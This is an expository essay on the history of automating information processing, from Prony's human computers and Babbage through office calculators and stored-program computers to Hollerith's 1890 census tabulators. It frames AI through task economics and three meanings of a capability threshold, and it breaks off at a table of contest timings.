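# The automation of information processing, from human computers to AI agents, and whether it has reached broad capability

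## What information processing is, and three things a threshold could mean

The automation of information processing is the transfer from people to machines of work that turns one form of data into another. Calculating, counting records, connecting telephone calls, keeping ledgers, translating and programming are all examples, and over two centuries machines have taken over some or most of each. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the most recent of these machines, and the open question is whether it differs in kind from the earlier ones.

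Both answers have defenders. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts a view of AI as a continuation of steam, electricity and computing, to which institutions adapt slowly, with a view of it as a rupture after which familiar trends are no longer a guide. Makrehchi accepts both views, treating most present uses as continuous with the past and some extreme ones as possible exceptions. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025), a theoretical paper, argues that the difference lies in the type of labour, since engines amplified muscle and AI amplifies thought. This distinguishes AI from a steam engine, but much less from an adding machine, which also helped with mental work. The relevant comparison is with earlier machines for mental work, and any claim that AI is "different in kind" from them has to be checkable.

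The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, counts abacuses, pencil arithmetic, calculators and computers as information-processing systems. Each uses a rule or algorithm (a procedure with definite steps) to transform an array of data into a new array. A cook who adapts a recipe for four to serve six does the same thing by multiplying each quantity by one and a half. The definition applies whether a person or a machine carries out the procedure, so it suits a comparison of the two. It is also very broad, with examples ranging from addition to producing an image from a medical scan. AI meets the definition, but that establishes nothing more about it.

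A simpler example, used from here on, is a clerk adding up a column of figures in a ledger, or book of accounts. Nordhaus reproduces a 1909 comparison by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column by hand and a minute and a half on a Burroughs machine. The company sold the machines, and Nordhaus notes that comparative studies from the period are rare, so the sixfold difference is probably a favourable estimate.

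### Tasks, jobs and rules

Adding the column is a task. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and distinguishes it from a skill, a worker's capacity for performing tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks. The US Labor Department's database of occupations, O*NET OnLine, lists 28 tasks for the present-day clerk in its entry *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. One of them includes totalling accounts, and others include banking cash, matching invoices with order forms, preparing payroll and answering the telephone.

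Because a job is a bundle of tasks, a machine that speeds up one task can save at most the time that task took. If a task fills a share $s$ of the working day and a machine makes it $k$ times as fast, the machine frees a share $s(1 - 1/k)$ of the day. Suppose the clerk spends a fifth of an eight-hour day adding, which is 96 minutes. A machine six times as fast cuts that to 16 minutes and frees 80, or one sixth of the day. Even an infinitely fast machine would free only 96 minutes. To free more, machines have to take over other tasks in the bundle. This is part of the reason an occupation can survive the mechanisation of its best-known task. The United States still had 1,613,400 bookkeeping clerks in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine, which projects a decline by 2034 and now lists operating accounting software as their first task.

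*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) sorts tasks by whether computers can do them, using a distinction that economists still use. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people do not understand the rules well enough to put them into computer code.

A routine task in this sense can still be hard. Most people struggle to add a long column of figures without a mistake, but the task is routine because the rule (add the units, carry the tens, move left) covers every case. Most adults can easily read a hurried or smudged figure in the same column, but Autor and colleagues gave a very similar task, deciphering the scrawled handwriting on a cheque, as an example of a nonroutine one. They took the explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell."

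The line between the two can shift even if machines get no smarter. Autor and colleagues repeat Herbert Simon's observation that control over the surroundings can substitute for flexibility. If a clerk keys in the figures, the adding machine doesn't have to read handwriting. A machine also doesn't have to copy everything the person did. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

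In 2003, Autor and colleagues wrote that tasks demanding flexibility, creativity or complex communication did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and that the binding constraint seemed to be the need for explicit instructions. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and is then trained further to follow instructions. Nobody has to write out the rules of a task for it. If such a system reliably does work whose rules no one can state, it has overcome the constraint on which the 2003 analysis rests. That would be a much better reason to suspect a difference in kind than the contrast between physical and mental work.

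### What happens to the work

Displacement is the loss of work people did when a machine takes over the task. Reinstatement is the growth of other work that employs people again. If an adding machine saves each of a firm's six clerks a sixth of a day, the firm can keep the same books with five clerks, which is displacement. Reinstatement occurs if the firm instead keeps all six and gives them work that nobody had time for before, such as a weekly statement of costs for each department.

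When adding becomes cheap, firms do more of it, but clerks don't gain if machines do the extra adding. Autor argues more generally that the use of routine tasks has grown enormously as their cost has fallen, but that the effect on the earnings of the workers who used to perform them is ambiguous at best.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat the two effects as opposing forces on the demand for labour. In their framework, new tasks in which people have the advantage always raise labour's share of income, and automation lowers it. They attribute the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer this from industry-level data and don't observe the tasks directly, so the split between the effects is only as reliable as their model.

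Reinstated work may not stay with people. Autor describes a usual sequence in which employers first give new tasks to workers, because workers can improvise, and machines become the cheaper way to do them once someone has codified the steps. The weekly cost statement may be automated, as the adding was. Employment then depends on how fast new tasks appear relative to how fast machines take over old ones.

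A machine can also raise the value of the work it leaves behind. Autor, Levy and Murnane expressed this in a small model of production:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital and $L_N$ is nonroutine labour. Computers and routine labour are added together, so one can replace the other unit for unit. Employers will therefore pay no more for a unit of routine work than the computer costs, and pay for routine work falls as computers get cheaper. Nonroutine labour multiplies the sum of the two. An extra unit of it adds $\beta\,[(L_R + C)/L_N]^{1-\beta}$ to output, an amount that grows as computer capital increases. For example, a clerk who explains discrepancies to customers is more productive when a computer supplies the totals at once. With $\beta$ at one half, doubling $L_R + C$ makes each hour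 of nonroutine work about 41 percent more productive.

The model assumes that machines can't do nonroutine work, and its prediction that nonroutine workers gain depends on that assumption. If $C$ could also substitute for $L_N$, pay for both types of labour would follow the price of the machine.

People often confuse generality with being a general-purpose technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) applies that name to technologies that come into wide use, keep improving and make innovation possible in the sectors that apply them. Its examples include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, and Nordhaus suggests that computers and software may be the ultimate case. An adding machine is not a general-purpose technology, since it makes adding cheaper and little else. But a general-purpose technology need not be a general machine. Nearly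 every industry adopted electricity, but a lamp and a motor are separate devices, each with one use.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Someone who claims that AI has crossed a threshold may mean a change in a measured trend, a change in what one system can do, or a change in the economy. The evidence for each is different.

A **trend break** is a lasting change in the growth rate of a measured quantity. For the ledger, that quantity might be the number of columns a firm can add for a dollar. Nordhaus finds such a break in the cost of computing, most probably in 1944. Confirming a break requires a long enough series before and after it, so nobody can do it in the year the break happens. A break also applies only to the quantity in the series, so a sudden speedup in adding would not improve the reading of smudged figures.

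A **breadth threshold** is the point at which one system can do most kinds of information work without anyone having to rebuild it for each. Claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, are claims of this type, although definitions of AGI differ. Both "rebuild" and "most" are ambiguous. A stored-program computer holds its instructions in memory and needs only a new program to take on a new task, so one could argue that it was general from the start. But somebody had to write each program, and for nonroutine tasks nobody knew how. The computer of 2003 therefore fell short whether or not a new program counts as rebuilding. "Most" could mean most tasks or most working hours. A system that did most of the 28 tasks on the bookkeeping clerk's list, but not the few that fill most of the day, would pass by the first measure and fail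 by the second.

An **economic threshold** is the point at which automation visibly changes total employment, income shares or growth. Capability alone is not enough to reach it, because cost determines what employers automate. In Autor's example, Nissan used industrial robots extensively in Japan but far more sparingly in India, where the robots could do the same work but wages were about a tenth as high.

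The ledger leads to the same conclusion. Burroughs assumed that a clerk earned eight dollars a week. If the clerk worked 48 hours, the seven and a half minutes the machine saved on each column were worth about two cents. A shop that added ten columns a week would save about 21 cents and had little reason to buy a machine, while a bank that added a thousand would save nearly 21 dollars, more than the pay of two clerks.

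The three thresholds can be reached decades apart, as computing shows. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. Nordhaus reasons that, to a first approximation, productivity growth in one type of capital affects the whole economy in proportion to that capital's share of the total. The same pace of improvement therefore mattered about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945. The calculation uses a simple production function, but the gap is large enough that considerable error would not erase it. Nordhaus concludes that rapid progress in computing became important for the overall economy only late in the century, some fifty years after the trend had broken. On breadth, Autor and colleagues still wrote in 2003 that very few computer systems could solve a new kind of problem or make a persuasive argument.

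The thresholds could also be crossed in other orders. If enough offices bought a machine that only adds, the loss of clerks' work could show up in national employment figures even though the machine could do nothing else. A system able to do nearly any information work would not change national totals if using it for each task cost more than paying a person.

A technological singularity is a fourth and much stronger kind of threshold, at which self-improving technology makes progress so fast that prediction fails or growth has no limit. Makrehchi takes the risk seriously but finds no true example in history. A system could cross the other three thresholds without causing a singularity.

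### The questions for each case

Machines took over calculation, record counting, telephone switching, clerical work, translation and programming at different times and to different degrees. Comparing these kinds of work fairly means asking the same questions about each.

- What did the machine do? The answer should name the task, since accounts of automation often name the job.
- How did it work? Here it matters whether somebody wrote out the rules or the system learned from examples.
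- How general was it, and what did it take to move the machine to a different task?
- What did it save, in time or money, and who did the measuring? The Burroughs figures show why the source matters.
- What happened to the workers? Displacement from a task may end in dismissal, in other work at the same desk, or in fewer new hires, and totals for an occupation can hide which.
- What did people still have to do? In the ledger example the clerk still read the figures, keyed them in and answered for the result.

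## Calculation: from human computers to the stored-program computer

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the word "computer" usually meant a person. Human computers were clerks who calculated by following set steps, and many thousands of them worked in commerce, government and research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. Their work was routine in that someone could write out every step, and managers were doing so long before any machine could carry out the steps reliably.

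### De Prony's logarithm factory

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so a printed table of logarithms lets a surveyor or navigator replace a long multiplication with an addition. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes how Prony took his method from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation, and resolved to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

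A few mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight planners trained in algebra turned the formulas into numbers and instructions. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did the adding and subtracting, in duplicate to expose errors, and entered the results by hand in seventeen folio volumes. *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (Grier, 2001) describes most of these workers as former servants of the aristocracy. Scientific American's *The Origin of Computing* describes most of them as hairdressers who had lost their trade in the Revolution.

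The method of differences allowed people with so little mathematics to produce logarithms. For example, the squares of 100, 101, 102 and 103 are 10,000, 10,201, 10,404 and 10,609. The gaps between them are 201, 203 and 205, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Adding 2 to 205 gives the next gap, 207, and adding 207 to 10,609 gives the square of 104, 10,816, without any multiplication.

The same thing works for any polynomial (a sum of whole-number powers of $x$, each multiplied by a constant). Taking differences lowers the highest power by one, so for a polynomial of degree $n$ the $n$th differences are constant:

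$$\Delta f(x) = f(x+1) - f(x), \qquad \Delta^n f(x) = \text{constant}$$

Over a short range, a polynomial can approximate the logarithm as closely as needed. Suppose a planner wants the logarithms of the numbers from 1000 upwards and calculates only the first row of the table below. A worker can then fill in the rest with two additions per row. Adding the first difference to the logarithm gives the next logarithm, and adding the second difference, which is negative, to the first difference gives the next first difference.

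| Number | Logarithm | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 3.0000000000 | 0.0004340775 | −0.0000004335 |
| 1001 | 3.0004340775 | 0.0004336440 | −0.0000004335 |
| 1002 | 3.0008677215 | 0.0004332105 | −0.0000004335 |
| 1003 | 3.0013009320 | 0.0004327770 | −0.0000004335 |
| 1004 | 3.0017337090 | | |

The true logarithm of 1003 is 3.0013009330, so the table is already wrong by one in the ninth decimal place. By 1010 the error reaches the seventh. This happens because the second difference is not quite constant. The planner can correct for it by adding columns for third and higher differences, or by supplying a fresh starting row before the error grows. The worker still only adds and subtracts, and does not need to know what a logarithm is.

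Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence. This was a manager's impression, but Daston shows that it remained influential for a long time because it suggested that mindlessness was an advantage in calculation. The tables were little used. Prony's team took nearly six years to make them according to Grier, or about ten according to Scientific American, and nobody ever published them in full.

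### Babbage replaces the adders on paper

The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw Prony's manuscript in Paris in 1819 and three years later proposed doing the same work by machine. His Difference Engine would use brass wheels to hold the columns of a difference table and perform the additions. According to Grier, Babbage claimed that it would have cut Prony's workforce from ninety-six people to twelve. The reduction of eighty-four roughly matches the size of the group that only added and subtracted. The mathematicians and planners would have stayed. Like the Burroughs comparison of clerk and machine, the estimate came from someone promoting a machine, which in this case did not yet exist.

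Babbage exhibited a small working model in 1822. He later finished only about a ninth of the full engine and used that part to calculate tables. Nordhaus writes that the British Museum tried to build the engine in the 1990s with early nineteenth-century technology, but that it failed to perform the designed tasks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history, however, builders completed Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2 from his designs in 1990, and it stands in a different museum, the Science Museum in London. That history mentions no failure, but it does not establish how well the engine calculates. Nordhaus gives no details, and his remark is too doubtful to count against the design. Better evidence comes from Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, who built a modified version and sold two. The one in the Registrar-General's office in London calculated and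 printed actuarial tables.

By 1834 Babbage had lost interest in a machine that made only tables. His Analytical Engine was to have a store for numbers, a "mill" that did arithmetic, and punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom, to control it. Its next step could also have depended on the result of the last one, which programmers now call conditional branching. A machine with these parts is not limited to one kind of calculation. His collaborator Ada Lovelace suggested that it might even compose music. But Babbage had not finished even a large model when he died in 1871, and a 1905 survey of calculating machines still consigned the idea to "fairyland".

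### Calculating machines in the office

Prony and Babbage thought adding was mechanical, but people went on doing it by hand for another century. Daston gives largely practical reasons: calculating machines were hard to build, expensive to buy and unreliable to use. The arithmometer, which the French businessman Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820, was the first to sell in any number, and by 1865 only about 500 existed. Nordhaus tried a variant of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. Keyboard machines expanded the market. Nordhaus estimates that makers produced 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. Scientists adopted machines more slowly than shopkeepers and insurers, and a 1933 survey of the available machines still found that mental calculation, with pen and printed tables, predominated in science.

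The calculating work that machines later took over was long and dull, though it could lead to advancement. In 1838 the seventeen-year-old Edwin Dunkin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, where he filled in printed forms to calculate the position of Mercury from eight in the morning until eight at night. The forms broke the calculation into steps, as Prony's planners had done. Dunkin later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

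Daston's best evidence of the effects of mechanisation comes from the office of the British *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables that the navy used for navigation. Its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, brought in commercial adding machines around 1930. Until then, he could tell one man, a Mr Doaken, to "do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished copy four or five months later. With machines, six or seven people shared the same job and followed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing the work took 20 to 30 percent of the total effort. Comrie also asked to rent a punched-card machine to calculate positions of the Moon, at an initial cost of £607, compared with £500 a year for the old method. He defended the extra expense by promising speed, accuracy and less mental fatigue later.

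The new methods were at least 20 percent cheaper, but it is unclear how much of the saving to credit to the machines, because Comrie changed the workforce at the same time. The office had relied on retired staff, clergymen and teachers who calculated at home for good pay. He replaced them with what he called "ordinary junior market labour", mostly unmarried women who had passed a competitive examination. They worked under close supervision because the machines could not leave the building. Even women with college degrees earned significantly less than men in this kind of work. Some of the saving came from lower wages, which the machines made possible by removing the need to know logarithms.

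The operators also did not get the rest that inventors had promised. Georges Bolle, who ran the accounts of a French railway, expected an operator to punch at most 300 cards of forty-five columns in a day of six and a half hours, and for only fourteen consecutive days a month. If she filled every column, that is one every 1.7 seconds. A 1931 study of railway operators on another machine counted sixteen steps in each calculation and concluded that nobody could sustain the attention required without rest. A typist's mind can wander once her fingers have learned the keyboard, but a machine operator who let her mind wander made errors.

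Daston concludes that the machines shifted the mental burden of calculation to other people rather than removing it. Operators had to stay vigilant, and supervisors had to divide each problem into steps small enough for machines and low-paid staff. She calls the supervisors' skill "analytical intelligence" and traces it back to Prony's seven or eight planners. Bolle's motto for it was "First organize, then mechanize." Her cases are an almanac office, an observatory and a railway, which all calculated on a huge scale, so the pattern may not hold for a shop with one adding machine. But she argues persuasively that the supervisors were doing something close to programming before programmable machines existed.

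### One machine, many procedures

War created demand for a faster machine. Soldiers aimed guns by looking up the angle in a firing table, and each of a table's roughly 3,000 entries required solving a differential equation. At the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, 200 human computers solved these equations by hand, taking two to three days for each, according to Scientific American. A differential analyser, a room-sized machine whose gears and shafts modelled the equation mechanically, could solve one in about twenty minutes. A full table still took 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous running.

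The ENIAC, which John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert completed at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, replaced moving parts with some 18,000 vacuum tubes and did 5,000 additions a second. A person who takes seven seconds to add two numbers would need nearly ten hours to match one second of its work. It could compute a trajectory in less time than the shell took to land. However, setting it up for a new problem took days, because operators had to rearrange many cables. That delay was tolerable for computing 3,000 similar trajectories, but for a problem solved only once, the wiring may take longer than doing the arithmetic by hand.

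The solution was to treat the instructions as data. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing had described an abstract machine that reads its instructions from the same memory that holds its numbers, and in June 1945 John von Neumann set out a practical design on this principle for the EDVAC, the ENIAC's successor. The Manchester "Baby" was the first general-purpose electronic machine to work this way, running a program of seventeen instructions on 21 June 1948.

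Max Newman, who led the Manchester laboratory, explained the idea to the Royal Society that year by imagining a memory made of numbered houses. Each house holds a number, and some of the numbers are orders. In his example the order 11, 13, 27, 4 means: take the numbers in houses 11 and 13, add them (4 is the code for adding), and put the sum in house 27. His notation is enough to write a program for the logarithm table above. Put the first logarithm in house 1, the first difference in house 2 and the second difference in house 3. Two orders then produce a new row:

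- 1, 2, 1, 4 adds the first difference to the logarithm and leaves the new logarithm in house 1.
- 2, 3, 2, 4 adds the second difference to the first difference and leaves the result in house 2.

With an added order to print house 1, another to go back to the beginning, and a test that stops the machine after the last row, the program does everything Prony's workers did. The same machine can total a column in a ledger if someone puts different numbers in the houses, with no change to the wiring.

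The stored program made one machine able to carry out any procedure that people can write down as a series of definite steps, given enough memory and time. Generality did not require a stored program, since the German engineer Konrad Zuse had a general-purpose machine running in 1941 that did not keep its program in memory. But the stored program eliminated the days of rewiring that a machine like the ENIAC needed between jobs. It also let a program alter its own instructions, since those were numbers too. Programs soon did more than arithmetic. On the commercial successor to the Baby, Dietrich Prinz ran a program that solved simple chess problems in November 1951, and by the summer of 1952 Christopher Strachey's program could play a complete game of draughts.

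The stored-program computer has the strongest claim to meeting a breadth threshold of any machine before the large language model, but people had to write its procedures. Von Neumann and his colleague Herman Goldstine published dozens of mathematical routines in 1947 and 1948, expecting that a low-status "coder" could easily turn them into working programs. Maurice Wilkes, who built the first practical stored-program computer, at Cambridge, found programming harder than that. He realized in 1949 that he would spend a good part of his remaining life finding errors in his own programs. Symbolic notations, and from 1957 the programming language Fortran, made programs easier to write, but someone still had to know the steps. Computers had taken over the work of Prony's adders, and people now had more planning to do than ever.

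### What happened to the cost

Nordhaus gathered price and performance figures for 253 devices and measured their computing power on a single index, with calculation by hand set to one. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty has roughly one unit of computing power.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so he linked several. For the earliest devices he used the time needed for an addition. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975 he used a formula that also counts memory, word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once) and the time for getting data in and out. Later machines have scores on suites of real programs, such as word processing, chess and fluid dynamics. One measure that can span nearly the whole period comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

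$$\text{power} = \frac{6 + \log_2(\text{memory}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{word length})}{(7\,t_{\text{add}} + t_{\text{mult}})/8}$$

The denominator of Moravec's formula is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication, and the numerator credits the amount of information handled. To test his linked index, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer, which took 315 and 60 seconds respectively. By Moravec's formula, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the linked index's 410 billion. But at the rough hand speeds given above, its arithmetic was only about 46 billion times as fast. The remaining factor of ten comes from the numerator, so the index does not measure speed alone.

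The table gives the typical (median) device of each period. The costs are in 2006 dollars, for a million units of computing.

| Period | Computing power (by hand = 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 3.4 cents |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | $0.000047 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | $0.00000000014 |

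The first cost is less mysterious than it looks. A million units by hand is a million seconds of work, or 278 hours, which Nordhaus prices at about $1.65 an hour. (The table skips the 1950s because the published figure of $76.40 is almost certainly a misprint. A cost of 76 cents would fit the growth rates he reports, and $76.40 would not.)

By the 1930s, mechanical calculators had cut the cost of calculation by a factor of five compared with hand work, and by 2000–2006 it had fallen by a further factor of nearly 700 billion. Nordhaus's regression estimates that the cost fell by 0.6 percent a year before 1945, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 45 percent a year in the decade after. These are logarithmic rates, and the second is equivalent to an ordinary fall of 36 percent a year, or a halving every year and a half. The most likely year for the break is 1944, but the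 data cannot distinguish it with confidence from the years on either side.

Nordhaus acknowledges that the early part of the series is shaky. He collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only twelve. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. He also had to assume that people multiplied by repeated addition on machines that could only add. Speed also depended on the operator's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus averaged 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator needed 120.

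An error of a factor of three matters for the claim that calculators cut costs fivefold, since the true figure might be two or fifteen. It hardly affects the trend break, because a factor of three is less than two and a half years of progress at the pace of the decade after 1945. This break has about the strongest evidence of any that people have claimed for information technology.

Nordhaus's series counts the cost of the machine and of running it but not the cost of software, and this omission is more relevant to generality. It hardly matters for an adding machine, whose main extra expense was a roll of paper. For a stored-program computer, it leaves out the expense of writing the procedures, a task Wilkes found so hard. The 700-billion-fold fall is in the price of carrying out steps that somebody has already worked out.

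The decline has since slowed for ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022 with industry benchmarks and chip prices. Their figures, converted from base-10 logarithms to percentages, show the cost of computing on a standard processor falling by about 36 percent a year in 2000–2005, the pace Nordhaus found for 1945–1955, then by 19 percent a year to 2015 and by 3 percent a year after that. The last figure is an average of four benchmarks, one of which shows costs rising. On graphics processors, the chips that run most machine learning, the cost fell by about 17 percent a year after 2015. The overall decline therefore depends on how much computing moved to graphics chips, a share Coyle and Hampton had to assume. They also compare chips, whereas Nordhaus compared whole computers.

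They doubt that any of this is holding back productivity. They think computing power is "in no way the binding constraint", and that the obstacle is the skills and reorganisation firms need to use it. Bolle said much the same about punched cards in 1929.

### What became of the human computers

Human computers remained after mechanical calculators arrived, and Daston thinks the machines may have increased the number of people involved. Demand for calculation grew through two world wars. In the 1930s the American government ran the Mathematical Tables Project, a relief scheme for the unemployed that deliberately avoided machines because its rules required labour-intensive methods. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch organised its workers, most of whom knew little arithmetic, much as Prony had organised his, and gave them self-checking procedures. They produced twenty-eight volumes of tables.

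Electronic machines did end the occupation. In 1950 two of the largest American computing groups finished building their own electronic computers, the SEAC and the SWAC. Once the machines were running, Grier writes, the human computers took other jobs, including operating the machines and checking programs by recalculating the results by hand. In the terms of displacement and reinstatement, the old task disappeared and some of the people moved to new, related tasks. Grier gives no count, so it is impossible to say how many moved and how many left. The checking jobs would also last only until people trusted the machines.

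Some of their knowledge survived in the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which two veterans of Blanch's project edited. The book grew out of a conference that the physicist Philip Morse organised for human computers in 1954, and it was among the best-selling scientific books for nearly thirty-five years.

### "Giant brains"

While the last human computers were still at work, some observers decided that the new machines could already think. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. According to *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, he expected computers to match the human brain quickly and then overtake it, and predicted they would translate languages, recognise speech and provide psychological therapy.

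Berkeley's argument depended on a very weak definition of a mechanical brain. He counted any machine that handles information, moves it from one part of itself to another, and has flexible control over the order of its operations. He gave readers instructions for building one at home, a device called Simon with two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper-tape readers. Such a simple device meets the definition, which is a good reason to distrust it. By this definition computers could already think in 1949, but that did not imply anything about whether they could translate a letter.

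The forecasts, by contrast, could fail, and for decades they did. One explanation is that the machines were too slow and had too little memory. A rival explanation is that nobody could write the procedure as a program, and a stored-program computer does nothing without one. The planners knew every step of calculating a logarithm, but people translate sentences and recognise voices using knowledge that they cannot write down as rules.

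Nordhaus's figures suggest that a lack of speed was not the only obstacle to automating tasks such as translation and transcription. The typical machine of the 1990s was some 24 million times as powerful as that of the 1940s, yet in 2003 Autor and colleagues still thought that the binding constraint was the need for explicit instructions. Speed did matter, because the neural networks that now translate and transcribe are trained on large sets of data, which takes an enormous amount of computing. But it became useful for these tasks only once a method existed that did not need written rules.

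Researchers lowered their claims about thinking machines in the 1950s. Turing argued in 1950 that educated people would accept the idea of a thinking machine only after another fifty years of progress. When the name "artificial intelligence" appeared in 1955, it covered only activities that were hard to program, such as using language and forming concepts. Communications of the ACM describes this as a retreat from the idea that every digital computer was already thinking.

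The narrower claim ran into the same difficulty. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote a program that proved textbook theorems in logic very well, and Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, was meant to apply the same techniques to other kinds of problems, but the results were disappointing. Chess programs eventually beat grandmasters, after decades of programming and improvements in hardware, but their methods were of little use for much else.

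## Counting records: the punched-card machines of the 1890 census

A census turns answers about individuals into totals for groups. The arithmetic is simpler than anything Prony's workers did, because a clerk only adds one each time, but the American census of 1890 required it many times over for nearly 63 million people. The Census Office in Washington leased electrical machines from Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the previous census. The machines did the counting and part of the sorting, and people still did the rest.

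### Why hand tallying fell behind

For the 1880 census, clerks went through the returns that enumerators had filled in door to door, made a mark for each person in the right square of a sheet, and then counted the marks. In *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889), Hollerith pictured the 1890 returns as a strip of paper with one person per line and the lines half an inch apart. The strip would be over 500 miles long, and clerks would have to go over it again and again to produce all the tables. They could instead copy each person's answers onto a card and sort the cards into piles, as Massachusetts had done in 1885 with two million cards weighing about 14 tons. By Hollerith's estimate, the national census would have needed 450 tons of cards, and a few cards in the wrong pile would have caused endless confusion.

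Population growth was part of the difficulty. Census tables also cross one characteristic with another, which multiplies the number of squares. Two sexes, three groups by race and birthplace, and a hundred single years of age make 600 squares. Adding four marital statuses (single, married, widowed and divorced) makes 2,400. That is too many for one clerk to search, so the office has to split the table and read the returns again for each part.

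The Office had already increased its age groups from 14 in 1860 to 25 in 1870 and more than 100 in 1880. It asked about marital status in 1880 but never compiled the answers, which Hollerith blamed on a lack of funds. Clerks had a device by Charles Seaton, the Office's chief clerk, that added up keystrokes on rollers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *From Tally Marks to Modern Computers*. They still did not finish the 1880 tables until 1887, according to the Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*.

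### One person's record

Before a machine could count, say, a 34-year-old English-born blacksmith who lived in New York and was not a citizen, a clerk had to turn the enumerator's handwriting into holes in a card. Hollerith explained why in *The Electrical Tabulating Machine*, a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society in London in 1894. He said it would be difficult to build a machine that read written cards.

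The card had 288 positions, each with its own meaning. Some recorded where a person was counted. Those holes were the same for everyone in an enumeration district, so a clerk could punch them through five or six cards at once. The clerk then punched each person's answers one at a time. Scientific American's *The Census Of The United States*, from August 1890, describes the pantograph punch used for this. The operator pressed a stylus into one of 240 labelled holes in a plate, and a linked punch made a hole at the matching point on the card. Each person needed about 18 or 20 holes.

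Hollerith used combinations of holes because giving every possible answer its own position would have made the card too large. One hole put the blacksmith in the five-year age group that began at 30, and another marked his year within the group. Twenty-one groups and five years take up 26 positions instead of a hundred. Occupations worked the same way, with one hole for a group of trades and another for the trade itself. Twenty-five positions for the group and 25 for the trade would distinguish 625 occupations.

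An operator then laid the card on a hard rubber plate, which had a small cup of mercury under each position, and pulled down a lid full of spring-loaded pins. The card pushed back every pin except those that met a hole. Those pins went through into the mercury and closed electrical circuits, and in each circuit an electromagnet moved the hand of a dial forward by one. The machine had forty dials, so one pull could record several facts about the blacksmith. At the end of a batch the operator copied down the totals and set the dials back to zero.

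Separate totals for men and for foreign-born people do not give the number of foreign-born men. Hollerith counted such combinations with relays, which are switches that one current closes to let another flow. He arranged them so that current reached the dial only if the card had both holes. He could add further conditions as long as he had enough relays and dials.

A table of 800 columns would still have needed 800 dials. Hollerith avoided this by placing a sorting box beside the press, with 24 compartments whose lids were opened by electromagnets. With the lids connected to the age holes, the blacksmith's card opened the lid for his age group. The operator dropped the card in with one hand and placed the next card in the press with the other. Once the cards were sorted into twenty age groups, forty dials were enough, but the cards had to go through the machine again. Hollerith told the Society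 that the cards went through four times in all.

The wiring also exposed some mistakes. If the clerk forgot to punch whether the blacksmith was a citizen, the machine would not count his card. While operators were counting blacksmiths, it would not count a carpenter's card that had been misplaced among them. But it would count a card with a wrong answer that was consistent with the other holes, such as a hole for "citizen" where the return said "alien".

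### The competition and the slow step

Hollerith won the work in a contest, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* dates to 1888. That date may be wrong, since Frank Leslie's Illustrated Newspaper's *The Hollerith Method Of Statistical Tabulation* still described his method as "under consideration" in October 1889. The three contestants processed 1880 returns from four areas of St Louis. Hollerith's rivals were both statisticians. Charles Pidgin copied the data onto coloured slips and William Hunt copied it onto cards, according to The Franklin Institute's *Case Files*. The table pairs the rivals' hours as the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* does.

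| Stage | Hollerith | Rival A | Rival B | Hollerith's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring the records | 72.5 hours | 100.5 hours | 144.5 hours | 1.4 and 2.0 times |
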